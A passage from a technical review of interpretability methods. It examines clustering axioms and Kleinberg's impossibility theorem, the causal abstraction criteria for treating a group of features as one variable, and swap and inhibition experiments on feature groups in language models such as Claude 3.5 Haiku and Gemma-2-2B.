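Most critics of the theorem object to consistency. In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David (2008) draw a dataset with six good clusters and change it in a way that the axiom allows. The six clusters remain, but they now form three tight bunches, and three clusters describe the data better. They accept that such a change should never make the original grouping worse, but Kleinberg's axiom also requires that no other grouping become better than the original.

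New structure can also appear inside a group. In the "Texas" example, three groups (cities, senators and "capital") are clearly the natural choice after the change. But these refine the original two groups, so a consistent and scale-invariant method that returned the two can never return the three, however distinct the cities and senators become. *Morse Theory and an Impossibility Theorem for Graph Clustering* (Strazzeri and Sánchez-García, 2018) treats this as the main problem with the consistency axiom.

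Kłopotek and Kłopotek cite proofs by Ackerman and others that scale invariance and richness still conflict with consistency when it is weakened to cover only shrinking distances within groups, or only stretching distances between them.

Strazzeri and Sánchez-García therefore limit how uneven the changes may be. In their version, monotonic consistency, a single function $\eta$ determines every change. A between-group distance $x$ becomes $\eta(x)$ and a within-group distance $x$ becomes $\eta^{-1}(x)$, where $\eta(0) = 0$ and

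$$|\eta(x) - \eta(y)| \ge |x - y|.$$

If two cities are no farther from each other than from a senator, the distance to the senator must now shrink by at least as much as the distance between the cities does. This rules out pulling the cities together and the senators together while keeping the two sets apart.

This axiom is compatible with scale invariance and richness. The method that proves this links each item to its nearest neighbour if that neighbour is unique and comes later in a fixed ordering of the items. The ordering is arbitrary in the theoretical version, which is a drawback because it affects the groups. For practical use, Strazzeri and Sánchez-García base the ordering on other information about the items. Someone grouping features could order them by their influence on the output, for example, but the distances don't contain that information.

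Kłopotek and Kłopotek object that when items are points in a space with a fixed number of dimensions, it may be impossible to shrink one cluster without changing its members' distances to everything else. They suggest moving a cluster's members straight towards its centre instead, and prove that k-means keeps its grouping under this change.

### Scoring groupings instead of producing them

Ackerman and Ben-David apply the axioms to quality scores instead of clustering methods. A score must not depend on the scale of the distances. For every partition (other than all items together or all apart), some set of distances must give it the best score. When distances change in favour of a partition, its score must not get worse. Another partition's score may improve more, so the objection to Kleinberg's version of this last axiom no longer applies.

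These requirements are compatible, and Ackerman and Ben-David's example of a measure that meets them all is the relative margin. Given one representative from each group, every other item has a ratio, which is its distance to the nearest representative divided by its distance to the second nearest. The relative margin is the lowest average ratio that any choice of representatives gives, and lower values are better.

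At first, dividing the eleven features into "Texas" and "capital" has a relative margin of 0.67, and dividing them into cities, senators and "capital" has a margin of 1. After the features within the city and senator groups move closer together, the first margin falls to 0.37 and the second to almost zero. Lower is better, so both groupings have improved, but the three-way grouping now ranks above the two-way one.

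However, choosing the partition with the best score is itself a clustering method, so with four or more items it still violates Kleinberg's consistency axiom. The three requirements also don't guarantee a sensible score. For example, a score that doubles the relative margin whenever two particular items are in different groups still meets all three. Ackerman and Ben-David add a fourth axiom to exclude scores that depend on the identity of the items.

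The theorems also explain why the quantity that k-means minimises is a poor guide to the number of groups. Splitting a group almost always lowers the total squared distance from points to their group centres, so the finer partition scores better whether or not the split is real. Dividing by the total when all points are in one group removes the dependence on scale but not this bias.

### Fixing the number of groups

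Partitions into exactly $k$ groups form an antichain, meaning that none can be made by splitting groups in another, because splitting a group would raise the number of groups. The conflict between the axioms therefore disappears if the user supplies $k$. Zadeh and Ben-David (2012), in *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering*, replace richness with $k$-richness, which requires only that the method can return every partition into $k$ groups. Single linkage that stops at $k$ groups satisfies $k$-richness, scale invariance and consistency.

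They then add two more requirements that make single linkage the only possible method. First, the result must depend only on how the distances rank by size. Second, it must depend only on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every item. Single linkage can work from this tree alone by cutting its $k - 1$ longest links.

This result depends largely on the added requirements. Zadeh and Ben-David show that minimising the total distance within groups also satisfies the three basic axioms. When distances within a partition's groups shrink and distances between groups grow, that partition's total falls by the full amount of the shrinkage, and no other partition's total can fall by more. *Characterizing Properties for Q-Clustering* (2012) makes the dependence even clearer by proving that one extra property singles out single linkage and another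 singles out a different method, Max-Sum.

Someone who wants a unique answer therefore has to justify the extra property. The spanning-tree requirement is hard to justify for features. Single linkage joins two very different features if a chain of intermediate ones connects them, and nothing about a transformer suggests that such a chain has to be one step in a computation.

### Missing links

Many networks have no link between most pairs of items. Strazzeri and Sánchez-García prove that the impossibility remains if distances exist only along the links of a fixed, connected network with at least three items. It remains even if richness only covers partitions in which every group is connected. Monotonic consistency again removes the conflict, if the ordering of the items is part of the input.

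But Kleinberg's impossibility theorem no longer holds if we use similarities instead of distances and let zero mean "no link". We can then meet all his conditions by putting two items in the same group whenever a chain of links connects them. Rescaling leaves every zero at zero, so the groups don't change. Raising similarities within groups removes no links, and similarities between groups are already zero and can't be lowered, so these changes can't split or merge groups either. Any partition is possible if we set similarities to one within its groups and zero between them. Kleinberg's proof fails here because it uses rescaling to turn a medium distance into a large one, and rescaling can't turn a positive similarity into zero.

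*ADAG*'s similarities include exact zeros because the method removes negative values. These zeros are unlikely to help much, since a few weak links would be enough to connect most of a circuit's neurons into one group.

### Hierarchies

*Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) keeps distances as the input but changes the output to a hierarchy, a set of groups in which any two either share no members or one contains the other. For example, a hierarchy can contain "Texas", "California" and a larger group of both.

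The axioms adapted for hierarchies require that, for every partition, some set of distances produces a hierarchy containing all of its groups. If a hierarchy contains a partition and the distances change in that partition's favour, the new hierarchy must still contain it, although other groups may appear or disappear. Relabelling the items must not change the result. The contradiction in Kleinberg's proof no longer arises, because one hierarchy can contain both the fine and the coarse partition.

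One kind of method that satisfies these axioms uses a separation ratio for each possible group $C$:

$$\varrho(C) = \frac{\text{largest distance between two members of } C}{\text{smallest distance from a member of } C \text{ to an outsider}}.$$

The method accepts every group whose ratio is below a chosen margin, which must be greater than 0 and at most 1. In the table from the proof, the ratio is 0.5/2 = 0.25 for "Texas" and for "California", about 0.17 for "capital", and 2/3 for the two states combined. A margin of 1 accepts all four groups, and a margin of 0.5 accepts all but the combined states. Doubling the distances doesn't affect the ratios, and changes that favour a group can only lower its ratio.

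Each margin gives a different method, so there are uncountably many. Single linkage also qualifies if it merges all tied groups at once. Average linkage, complete linkage and Ward's method do not, even with that adjustment. For certain data, some pairs of qualifying methods produce groups that could not all belong to one hierarchy.

Despite this variety, Kuroda and colleagues prove that the methods share some structure. Each method that satisfies the axioms has a margin below which it accepts every group, so all the methods in any finite collection accept every group below the smallest of their margins. Kuroda and colleagues call this shared part the backbone.

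But the margin could be tiny. A method with a margin of 0.1 would reject every group in the table. The only groups that all the methods accept are single items and the whole set, because for any other group some method is strict enough to reject it. Kuroda and colleagues get a firmer result by also requiring that, if the distances already describe a perfect hierarchy, the method must return exactly that hierarchy. Every remaining method accepts any group with a ratio below 1, meaning any group whose members are all closer to one another than any of them is to an outsider.

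A hierarchy seems to suit features, because feature splitting produces finer and finer versions of the same concept. But the usual diagram has one level of boxes, so someone has to choose which groups in the hierarchy to draw. Kuroda and colleagues point out that Kleinberg's theorem applies again here, since a fixed rule for choosing the groups from distances would turn the hierarchical method into an ordinary clustering method.

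### Which axiom should a feature-grouping method give up?

Arora and colleagues give up richness when they choose *k* for *ADAG* by hand. If they set *k* to 64, the algorithm will return 64 groups whether the model uses five steps or a hundred. *ADAG* probably breaks consistency as well, because its spectral clustering approximately minimises the normalised cut, and Kłopotek and Kłopotek cite work showing that this is equivalent, in a certain sense, to k-means.

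Scale invariance may be the easiest axiom to give up. The axiom makes sense when the units are arbitrary, but cosine similarity has a fixed scale, where 1 always means the same direction. A researcher could link every pair of features whose similarity exceeds a threshold, which is single linkage with a fixed distance cutoff. That rule satisfies the consistency axiom and lets the number of groups vary from one circuit to another.

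The threshold would need a justification, which the similarities alone can't provide. Measured effects could justify it, as they did the 0.96 threshold in Li's experiments on vision models.

The theorem also concerns how a method behaves on every possible set of distances, while a researcher is studying one model. A method that violates consistency on some hypothetical data may still group this model's features correctly. Ackerman and Ben-David reject the common reading that the theorem proves clustering can't be defined, and the theorem gives even less reason to conclude that a given model has no correct grouping.

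Clustering by distances between activations has a more serious limit, which a simpler argument shows without axioms. Suppose feature $e$ has the same activations in two models on every text, and so does feature $f$. In the first model, later layers use only the difference $e - f$. In the second, one later feature uses $e$ and an unrelated one uses $f$. A method that uses only these distances must treat the pair the same way in both models. If the pair is one variable in the first model and two in the second, the method is wrong about at least one model.

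Agreement between methods doesn't solve this problem. The two features in the echo pair are practically zero distance apart, so almost any backbone would include the pair, even though one of the features does nothing.

Researchers can add the missing information, as *ADAG* does with its contribution profiles. Kleinberg's theorem still applies to distances computed from such profiles, but those distances could distinguish the two models. Researchers can also test groups after forming them. Birardi and Paulo do this with large-scale interventions, according to *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which borrows their grouping procedure. In the imaginary case, one intervention would be enough to tell the models apart. Raising $e$ and $f$ by the same amount would change nothing downstream in the first model but would change both later features in the second.

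## What does causal abstraction require of a grouping?

Interventions can distinguish two models with identical activations, but a researcher still needs to know what results to expect if a group of features is a single variable. The theory of causal abstraction defines when a group counts as one. It addresses a problem also found in medicine and economics, where people often replace several variables with their sum or average, and the new variable can give wrong predictions even when every measurement is accurate.

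### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate this with cholesterol. One kind, LDL, causes heart disease, and another, HDL, helps prevent it. In their invented numbers, total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of the two is high:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
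| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Suppose a doctor brings a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The patient's risk of heart disease is then 0.1 if they end up with high HDL and 0.8 if they end up with high LDL. About 48% of the imaginary population has heart disease, so the same change in the total can lower the risk or raise it.

Observational data would not solve this problem. About 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease, because high LDL is more common than high HDL. That figure is accurate for the population, but it does not predict the rate of heart disease under either treatment. A randomised trial would not reveal the problem, because it would measure only the effect of the treatment it used. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes real trials that contradicted one another,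 with higher total cholesterol seeming to reduce heart disease in some and increase it in others.

Spirtes and Scheines then change the probabilities of heart disease to 0.1 for a low total, 0.3 for a medium one and 0.8 for a high one, regardless of which kind of cholesterol is high. Now the total is enough to predict heart disease. But HDL also causes another disease in their example, with probability 0.9 when it is high and 0.2 when it is low. The total can't predict how a treatment would affect that disease, so whether a summary is adequate depends on which effect it is used to predict.

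By the same reasoning, any two settings of a feature group that have the same summary value must have the same effects downstream. For example, if a researcher summarises five "Texas" features by their total activation, then moving activation from one feature to another while keeping the total fixed must not change anything later in the model.

### Two routes to the same result

To state this rule for a whole model, we need to define a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses a version without probabilities because it focuses mainly on neural networks. A causal model has a set of variables, and each variable has a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes it from the other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant.

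Now take a detailed model $\mathcal{L}$ and a simpler model $\mathcal{H}$. A function $\tau$ turns each full state of the detailed model into a state of the simpler one, for example by adding up activations. Another function, $\omega$, translates interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the simpler one. The two models are consistent if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ translates,

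$$\tau(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}),$$

where Solve gives the values of all the variables once every mechanism has run. On the left, we intervene on the detailed model, let it run and then summarise the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then let the simpler model run. Total cholesterol fails because the left side depends on how the treatment reaches a medium total, while the right side has only one answer for "set the total to medium".

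Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this condition as a comparison of probability distributions, and they call a simpler model that meets it an exact transformation. They also put two restrictions on $\omega$. Every intervention on the simpler model must correspond to at least one on the detailed model, and $\omega$ must preserve order. If one intervention extends another by fixing more variables, their translations must be related in the same way.

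Without the order restriction, two interventions that can be combined in the detailed model can contradict each other in the simpler model. Suppose $X_1$ is normally 1 and the simpler model contains only the sum $X_1 + X_2$. Fixing $X_2$ at 0 then translates to "set the sum to 1". Fixing $X_1$ at 0 as well translates to "set the sum to 0", which contradicts the first intervention.

Rubenstein and colleagues emphasise that exactness depends on which interventions we allow. Total cholesterol would be a good variable if everyone had the same HDL level and no treatment could change that level. So a claim that a supernode is a single variable is incomplete unless it specifies the interventions it covers.

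### Which interventions count?

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive. If any two unrelated models have fixed inputs and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing, each model is an exact transformation of the other. The map $\tau$ in each direction just sends every state of one model to the single state that the other reaches. With few inputs and few interventions, almost nothing constrains the simpler model. A supernode diagram tested on one prompt with one ablation has the same problem.

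The freedom to choose $\omega$ can also hide a causal connection, depending on which interventions we allow. Suppose $X_2$ copies $X_1$ in one model, while the two variables are unrelated in another. If we can set only $X_1$ in the first model, and can only set both variables to the same value in the second, each model is again an exact transformation of the other.

Beckers and Halpern therefore require the simpler model to work for every possible input, and they derive $\omega$ from $\tau$. Under their rule, a detailed intervention counts as setting a high-level variable to some value only if $\tau$ maps the detailed states it allows onto exactly the high-level states with that value.

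They give the example of an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the simpler model contains only the number of yes votes in each group. Fixing all 33 votes in a group counts as an intervention on the group because it fixes the total. Fixing a single vote as yes does not count, since the total could still be anywhere from 1 to 33.

By this rule, ablating one of five "Texas" features and letting the others respond is not an intervention on "Texas". To test the group as a variable, a researcher has to set all five. The most direct test would compare two settings of the five features with different individual values but the same summary.

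### One group for each variable

Beckers and Halpern define two stricter relations. In a strong abstraction, every possible intervention on the simpler model has a counterpart in the detailed one. A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable also has its own group of detailed variables. The groups don't overlap, and a separate function summarises each one:

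$$\tau(x) = \big(\tau_1(x_{G_1}),\ \tau_2(x_{G_2}),\ \dots,\ \tau_k(x_{G_k})\big).$$

Here $x_{G_1}$ contains the values of the variables in the first group, and so on. Any leftover variables go into a set that the simpler model ignores. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that specifying the summary for each group is enough to determine $\tau$.

A diagram with boxes for "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" is a constructive abstraction only if each box stands for a separate group of features, one value summarises each group, and the arrows predict what happens when someone sets those values.

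Overlapping groups are a problem because their variables can't always be set independently. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, one high-level variable counts the black pixels in the upper half of a 100-by-100 grid, and another counts those in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so nobody can set one count to 5,000 and the other to zero. A feature for "blue square" creates the same difficulty if a researcher wants it in both a colour group and a shape group.

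Geiger and colleagues consider such overlap normal in neural networks, since a concept is often spread across neurons that also represent other concepts. They therefore re-describe the activations with new variables and group those instead. For example, if a network has rotated two quantities by 20 degrees, each neuron mixes both, and rotating the activations back separates them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls the function that converts activations into the new variables an alignment map. It must be reversible so that a researcher can change one of the new variables and convert the result back into activations.

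A sparse dictionary also re-describes activations, but it doesn't quite fit this scheme, because it has many more features than there are activations and reconstructs them imperfectly. A grouping of its features can be an exact abstraction of the replacement model. If the replacement model were an exact transformation of the original model, the grouping would be exact for the original too, because exact transformations can be chained. But the replacement model only approximates the original, so the grouping might not hold for the original.

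A further condition, from *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024), is that no causal path leaves a group and later returns to it. Suppose a "Dallas" group has one feature in layer 5 and another in layer 15, and a "Texas" feature in layer 10 receives input from the first and sends output to the second. "Dallas" is then both a cause and an effect of "Texas". Geiger and colleagues allow simpler models to contain loops like this, but the arrows then no longer describe a sequence of steps. Supernodes can contain features from several layers, so it would be worth checking them for loops.

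The definition is less strict about members that do nothing. For example, the echo pair can still form one group in a constructive abstraction if the summary leaves out the feature that does nothing. So even an exact constructive abstraction would not show that every member of a group does something.

A correct simplification may also not be a grouping. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from a few technical exceptions, every strong abstraction is constructive, meaning that its high-level variables correspond to separate groups of detailed variables. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive. If a model's true high-level description were like this, no division of its features into separate groups would capture it.

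### When is one number enough?

If the effects of a group's members simply add up, we can work out exactly when a single macro-variable is enough. Let $x$ be the list of the members' activations and $y$ the list of values of some downstream targets, such as later features or output scores. Then

$$y = Wx + c,$$

where $c$ is everything that reaches the targets from outside the group. Each column of $W$ belongs to one member, and it says how much each target changes when that member's activation rises by one.

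Suppose the macro-variable is a weighted sum of the activations, $m = v^\top x$. Take two settings of the group with the same value of $m$, and let $d$ be the difference between them, so $v^\top d = 0$. The two settings must also have the same effects, so $Wd = 0$ for every $d$ with $v^\top d = 0$.

Each row of $W$ is a list of weights for one target. If the row gives zero for every $d$ for which $v$ gives zero, the row must be a multiple of $v$. All the rows are therefore multiples of the same list of weights, and we can write

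$$W = u v^\top.$$

A matrix of this form has rank one, unless the group has no effect and $W$ is zero. Conversely, if $W = uv^\top$, then $y = um + c$, so $m$ determines the group's entire effect on the targets.

Every member must affect the targets in the same proportions, but the members' effects can differ in overall size or sign. A plain sum gives every member a weight of one, so it is enough only if the effects are also equal in size and sign.

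Consider two features $p$ and $q$ that affect two targets. Raising $p$ by one changes the targets by (1, 1), and raising $q$ by one changes them by (2, 2):

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The macro-variable $p + 2q$ is enough, because both targets rise by this amount. The sum $p + q$ is not, because setting $p = 2$ and $q = 0$ raises each target by 2, while setting $p = 0$ and $q = 2$ raises each by 4, even though the sum is 2 in both cases.

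Now take features $r$ and $s$ with effects (1, 1) and (1, −1):

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first target changes by $r + s$ and the second by $r - s$. The matrix of coefficients has rank two, so no single weighted sum of $r$ and $s$ determines both changes.

A more complicated continuous formula would not help, because any continuous function that maps two freely varying numbers to one gives some different pairs the same value. A discontinuous function can avoid this by interleaving digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324. The result is technically a single macro-variable, but it still encodes both numbers. Sutter and colleagues show that unrestricted maps make causal abstraction trivial, which is a good reason to require simple summaries.

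If there is only one target, $W$ has one row, so its rank can't exceed one and some weighted sum will always be enough, whatever features are in the group. In this linear setting, a researcher who measures only the score for "Austin" therefore can't show that a group contains more than one variable. They need at least two targets that the members might affect in different proportions.

Xia and Bareinboim's main example has the same structure. A food scientist wants to replace the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish with its calories, $4C + 9F + 4P$, to study the dish's effect on body mass index. In the linear case, the replacement works if body mass index responds to a gram of carbohydrate, fat and protein in the ratio 4 : 9 : 4. If the scientist also wanted to predict blood sugar from calories, blood sugar would have to respond in the same ratio, which is much less plausible.

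In an attribution graph, the connection strengths $w_{s \to t}$ from a group's members to later features form a matrix like $W$. Researchers could check how close a supernode comes to rank one by dividing the square of the matrix's largest singular value by the sum of the squares of all its singular values. The result is the share of the squared effects that the best single weighted sum can reproduce. It is one half for $r$ and $s$, but 99.95% for two features with effects (1, 1) and (2, 1.8). The check would cover only the replacement model's direct connections, with attention patterns frozen, so researchers would still have to test the group in the original model.

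An exact rank of one is probably rare in a large group with many targets. Spirtes and Scheines make a similar point about their second set of probabilities, where the total is enough only because two of the probabilities happen to be equal. Feature splitting could make near-equality more common, since fragments of one concept may well have similar effects.

Whether a group passes also depends on how the researcher groups the targets. Suppose two features have effects (1, 1) and (2, 0) on two targets. The matrix has rank two, but raising either feature by 1 raises the total of the targets by 2. If later layers use only that total, the plain sum of the two features is enough. Rubenstein and colleagues prove more generally that if every column of the matrix has the same total, the average of the members and the average of the targets form an exact transformation, provided that interventions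 always set all the members or all the targets together. So a "Texas" group might be correct if the researcher treats "say Austin" as one unit and incorrect if they split it into several.

### Members that always move together

Suppose $r$ and $s$ are equally active on every text. A researcher who records them would see only rows like the first three:

| $r$ | $s$ | Sum | Change in first target | Change in second target |
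|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | −2 |

In the first three rows, the sum predicts both targets perfectly, and the second target appears unaffected by the group, although each feature has a strong effect on it. The last two rows have the same sum as the second row but different effects, so the sum fails to predict them. More data like the first three rows would not reveal this, nor would ablating or doubling both features together.

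Whether this makes the group wrong depends on which settings the summary must cover. Beckers and Halpern define the summary for every possible setting of a group, so the sum fails their definition. Geiger and colleagues allow the summary to be undefined for some settings, so the sum meets their definition if a researcher leaves it undefined wherever $r$ and $s$ differ.

The narrower claim is reasonable for someone who only wants to explain the model's behaviour on ordinary text. It also meets Craver and colleagues' condition that an experiment should keep a part within its normal range. But the claim does not cover an edit that changes $r$ alone, or a new kind of text on which the two features no longer vary together.

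### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention is a kind of patching that avoids arbitrary values. The researcher runs the model on one input, the base, but gives a group of features the values it takes on another input, the source. If the group represents a high-level variable, the output should match what the simpler model gives on the base when that variable is set to its value on the source.

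Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network they built by hand. The input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a triangle, square or pentagon. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then checks whether the two answers agree.

In the network, four neurons encode the difference between the first two shapes, and four others do the same for the second pair. These neurons carry more information than the algorithm's true-or-false variables, since their values for a triangle and a square differ from their values for a triangle and a pentagon. The abstraction still holds because all the settings that mean "these shapes don't match" have the same effect on the network's answer.

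Suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In the source input, the first pair is a square and a triangle. If we replace the first group's values with those from the source, the network should treat both pairs as mismatched and answer "true", and it does.

The network has only 81 possible inputs, so Geiger and colleagues could check every combination of base and source. Each group has 6,561 combinations, and replacing both groups from separate sources gives another 531,441. The network and the algorithm agree in every case.

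Researchers using this method don't have to choose the summary functions. Once they have proposed the groups and matched the model's inputs to the algorithm's, they run both on each input and pair the group's setting with the algorithm's value. This can fail if two inputs produce the same setting but different values. For example, if a proposed "state" group had identical activations on prompts about Dallas and Oakland, the same setting would have to be paired with both Texas and California. The group could not represent the state, and the missing information would have to be somewhere else in the model.

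A real language model rarely matches a simple algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested swaps for which the two outputs agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big\{\text{model output after swap } j = \text{algorithm output after matching swap}\big\}.$$

For a language model, agreement usually means that its most likely next token is the one the algorithm predicts.

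### What can a high score miss?

*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) is a paper on finding the parts of a network that match a given variable. It states that a high score supports the match on the tested pairs but does not by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

Researchers can test only a sample of the possible swaps. If 300 randomly chosen swaps all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at a 95% confidence level. The estimate also applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Questions about state capitals, for example, provide no evidence about how the same "Texas" features behave in a story about oil.

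A swap test may also be too easy to pass. In the shapes task, a random base and source agree about whether the first pair matches in five cases out of nine, and in those cases the swap should not change the answer. Swapping neurons that have no effect would therefore score about 56%. A score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the swap should have changed the algorithm's output.

The score also compares only final outputs, so it doesn't check whether intermediate variables have the values that the algorithm predicts. A swap that lowers the probability of "Austin" from 96% to 40% counts as no change if "Austin" is still the most likely token.

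Interchange interventions use only settings that occur on some input, so the problem with $r$ and $s$ remains. If the two features are equally active on every text, every source gives them equal values, and the plain sum gets a perfect score. Taking $r$ from one source and $s$ from another would expose the difference while keeping each feature within its normal range.

Finally, an average can hide large errors. Geiger and colleagues define a general measure of approximate abstraction, in which the researcher chooses how to measure the error, which interventions to include and how to combine the results. One of their examples compares the last digit of the sum of two whole numbers with the sum of their last digits. The two differ by 10 when there is a carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, and otherwise agree. The average error is therefore 4.5, the largest error is 10,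 and the accuracy is 55%. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest error, which is better for ruling out rare but serious failures. For a language model, though, nobody can compute the largest error over all possible prompts.

### Learning the simpler model

With the definitions above, a researcher can check a proposed simpler model against a detailed one. Xia and Bareinboim want to learn the simpler model from data when the detailed mechanisms are unknown. They group the variables, then group the values each set of variables can take. In the food example, all combinations of carbohydrate, fat and protein with the same calories form one group of values. They then train a neural network to act as the simpler causal model, using the available data and some assumptions about which variables affect which.

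In the basic version of their method, the researcher supplies the groups, though a later part of the paper relaxes this by learning a representation of each variable. People who study language models have almost the opposite problem, because they know every detail of the network's mechanisms and can run any intervention, but don't know which groups to use.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, use category theory, the mathematics of how processes fit together, to unify several of these definitions. They treat each intervention as a query that can be run on both models. The basic condition is still that summarising before or after a query gives the same result. Exact transformations, constructive abstractions and abstractions based on interchange interventions then differ mainly in which queries they include and whether the researcher translates queries upwards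 or downwards.

Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter relation, mechanism-level abstraction. An ordinary constructive abstraction must give the right results for interventions on the model as a whole. In a mechanism-level abstraction, each mechanism of the simpler model must also correspond to its own piece of the detailed model, and the two must agree in isolation. For the Dallas diagram, this would require a specific part of the network to compute "say Austin" from the boxes that feed into it. They work out which groupings can satisfy the condition, but leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy it.

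## What have interventions on groups of features shown?

Most published experiments on groups of features are simpler than the tests that the theory of causal abstraction calls for. A researcher turns all the features in a group up or down by the same factor and checks how the model's answer changes. These experiments have shown that many groups contain features that affect the answer, and sometimes that different groups have different functions. There is much less evidence about whether the groups have the right boundaries, because testing this requires comparing different groupings of the same features.

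### Inhibiting and swapping groups on the Dallas prompt

On the Dallas prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers "Austin" with 98% probability. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one group at a time by setting each of its features to −2 times its original activation. They then measured the activity of the other groups and the model's new answer.

Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". The model still named state capitals, but the wrong ones, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to give answers that were not capitals. These results fit the two paths in the attribution graph. However, not every group had a large effect, and one inhibition left "Austin" at 91%.

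Lindsey and colleagues tried five swaps, including the one from Texas to California. In each, they kept the "Texas" group at −2 times its original activation and switched on features from a parallel prompt about another place.

| Group switched on | Factor | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
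| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

This is much better evidence than the loss of "Austin", since random damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce "Constantinople". Later layers evidently use these features to determine whose capital to name. The last three swaps needed a larger factor, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for places other than US states may fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt. A factor of 8 also takes features far outside their normal range.

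Such experiments agree with the attribution graph partly by construction. The researchers hold the model at the altered values up to a chosen layer, which prevents knock-on effects before that layer, so direct effects on earlier features match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

Results can also depend on where researchers intervene. On a prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each group's activations and chose, for each group, the range of layers where this suppressed the answer most. This is a sensible way to test whether a group can affect the answer. But the same search would also make a set of unrelated features look more important, so a fair comparison has to try as many layer ranges for the unrelated set as for the group.

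It can also be hard to know what result to expect from intervening on a group. Haiku normally answers 95 to 36 + 59. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 of 59 should produce 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the first result.

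The Dallas experiments have no matched control (a comparison set of features chosen without regard to the grouping), so they don't show how much of each effect depends on these particular groups.

### How probe prompting forms its groups

The largest set of swap experiments comes from probe prompting, which Birardi (2025) introduced in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. The paper's first version contained no interventions. In a June 2026 revision, Birardi and Paulo added thousands, all on Gemma-2-2B.

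The method starts with an attribution graph and keeps the features that together account for 95% of the influence. A language model then writes probe prompts that vary the original. For a question about the state containing Wilmington, the probes include "The capital city of Delaware is Dover" and "A state in the United States is Delaware". The pipeline records each feature's behaviour on every probe, including the token on which it is most active, how closely its activity resembles its activity on the original prompt, and how concentrated that activity is:

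$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{\text{peak} - \text{mean}}{\text{peak}}.$$

A feature with activations of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on five tokens has a sparsity of 0.8, while one with activations of 10, 8, 7, 8 and 7 has a sparsity of 0.2. The full set of measurements is the feature's activation signature. Fixed rules use the signature to give each feature a role:

| Role | Typical behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
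| Dictionary | Most active on the same word in at least 80% of probes | A feature for "iPhone" |
| Concept | Active on several related words | A feature for "Edward", "Hopper" and "Nighthawks" |
| Relationship | Activity spread across the sentence, with a median sparsity below 0.45 | A feature active on "capital", "state" and "Delaware" |
| Say X | In layer 7 or later, and most active on words such as "is" that come just before an answer | A feature that promotes "founder" |

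Each feature also gets a name. A "say X" feature takes its name from the nearest content word within seven tokens. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

In the revision, moving any of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. The number of roles is less certain, since three ordinary clustering methods found 8, 10 and 13 types of feature in the same measurements.

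A group's name can be more specific than what its features do. Birardi and Paulo found 15 features that belong to "Say (Austin)" on the Dallas prompt and to "Say (Sacramento)" on the Oakland prompt. These features probably promote state capitals in general, and their more specific names probably come from the surrounding words in the probes.

### Swapping one entity for another

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo gave the model a prompt about one entity and tried to make it answer as if the prompt were about another. They multiplied the original entity's features by −2 and the new entity's features by 20. In one successful case, the prompt asked who wrote the book featuring Holden Caulfield. After they reversed 11 features and amplified 63 from the graph for Katniss Everdeen, the model answered "Suzanne", the first name of the author of *The Hunger Games*, with about 95% probability.

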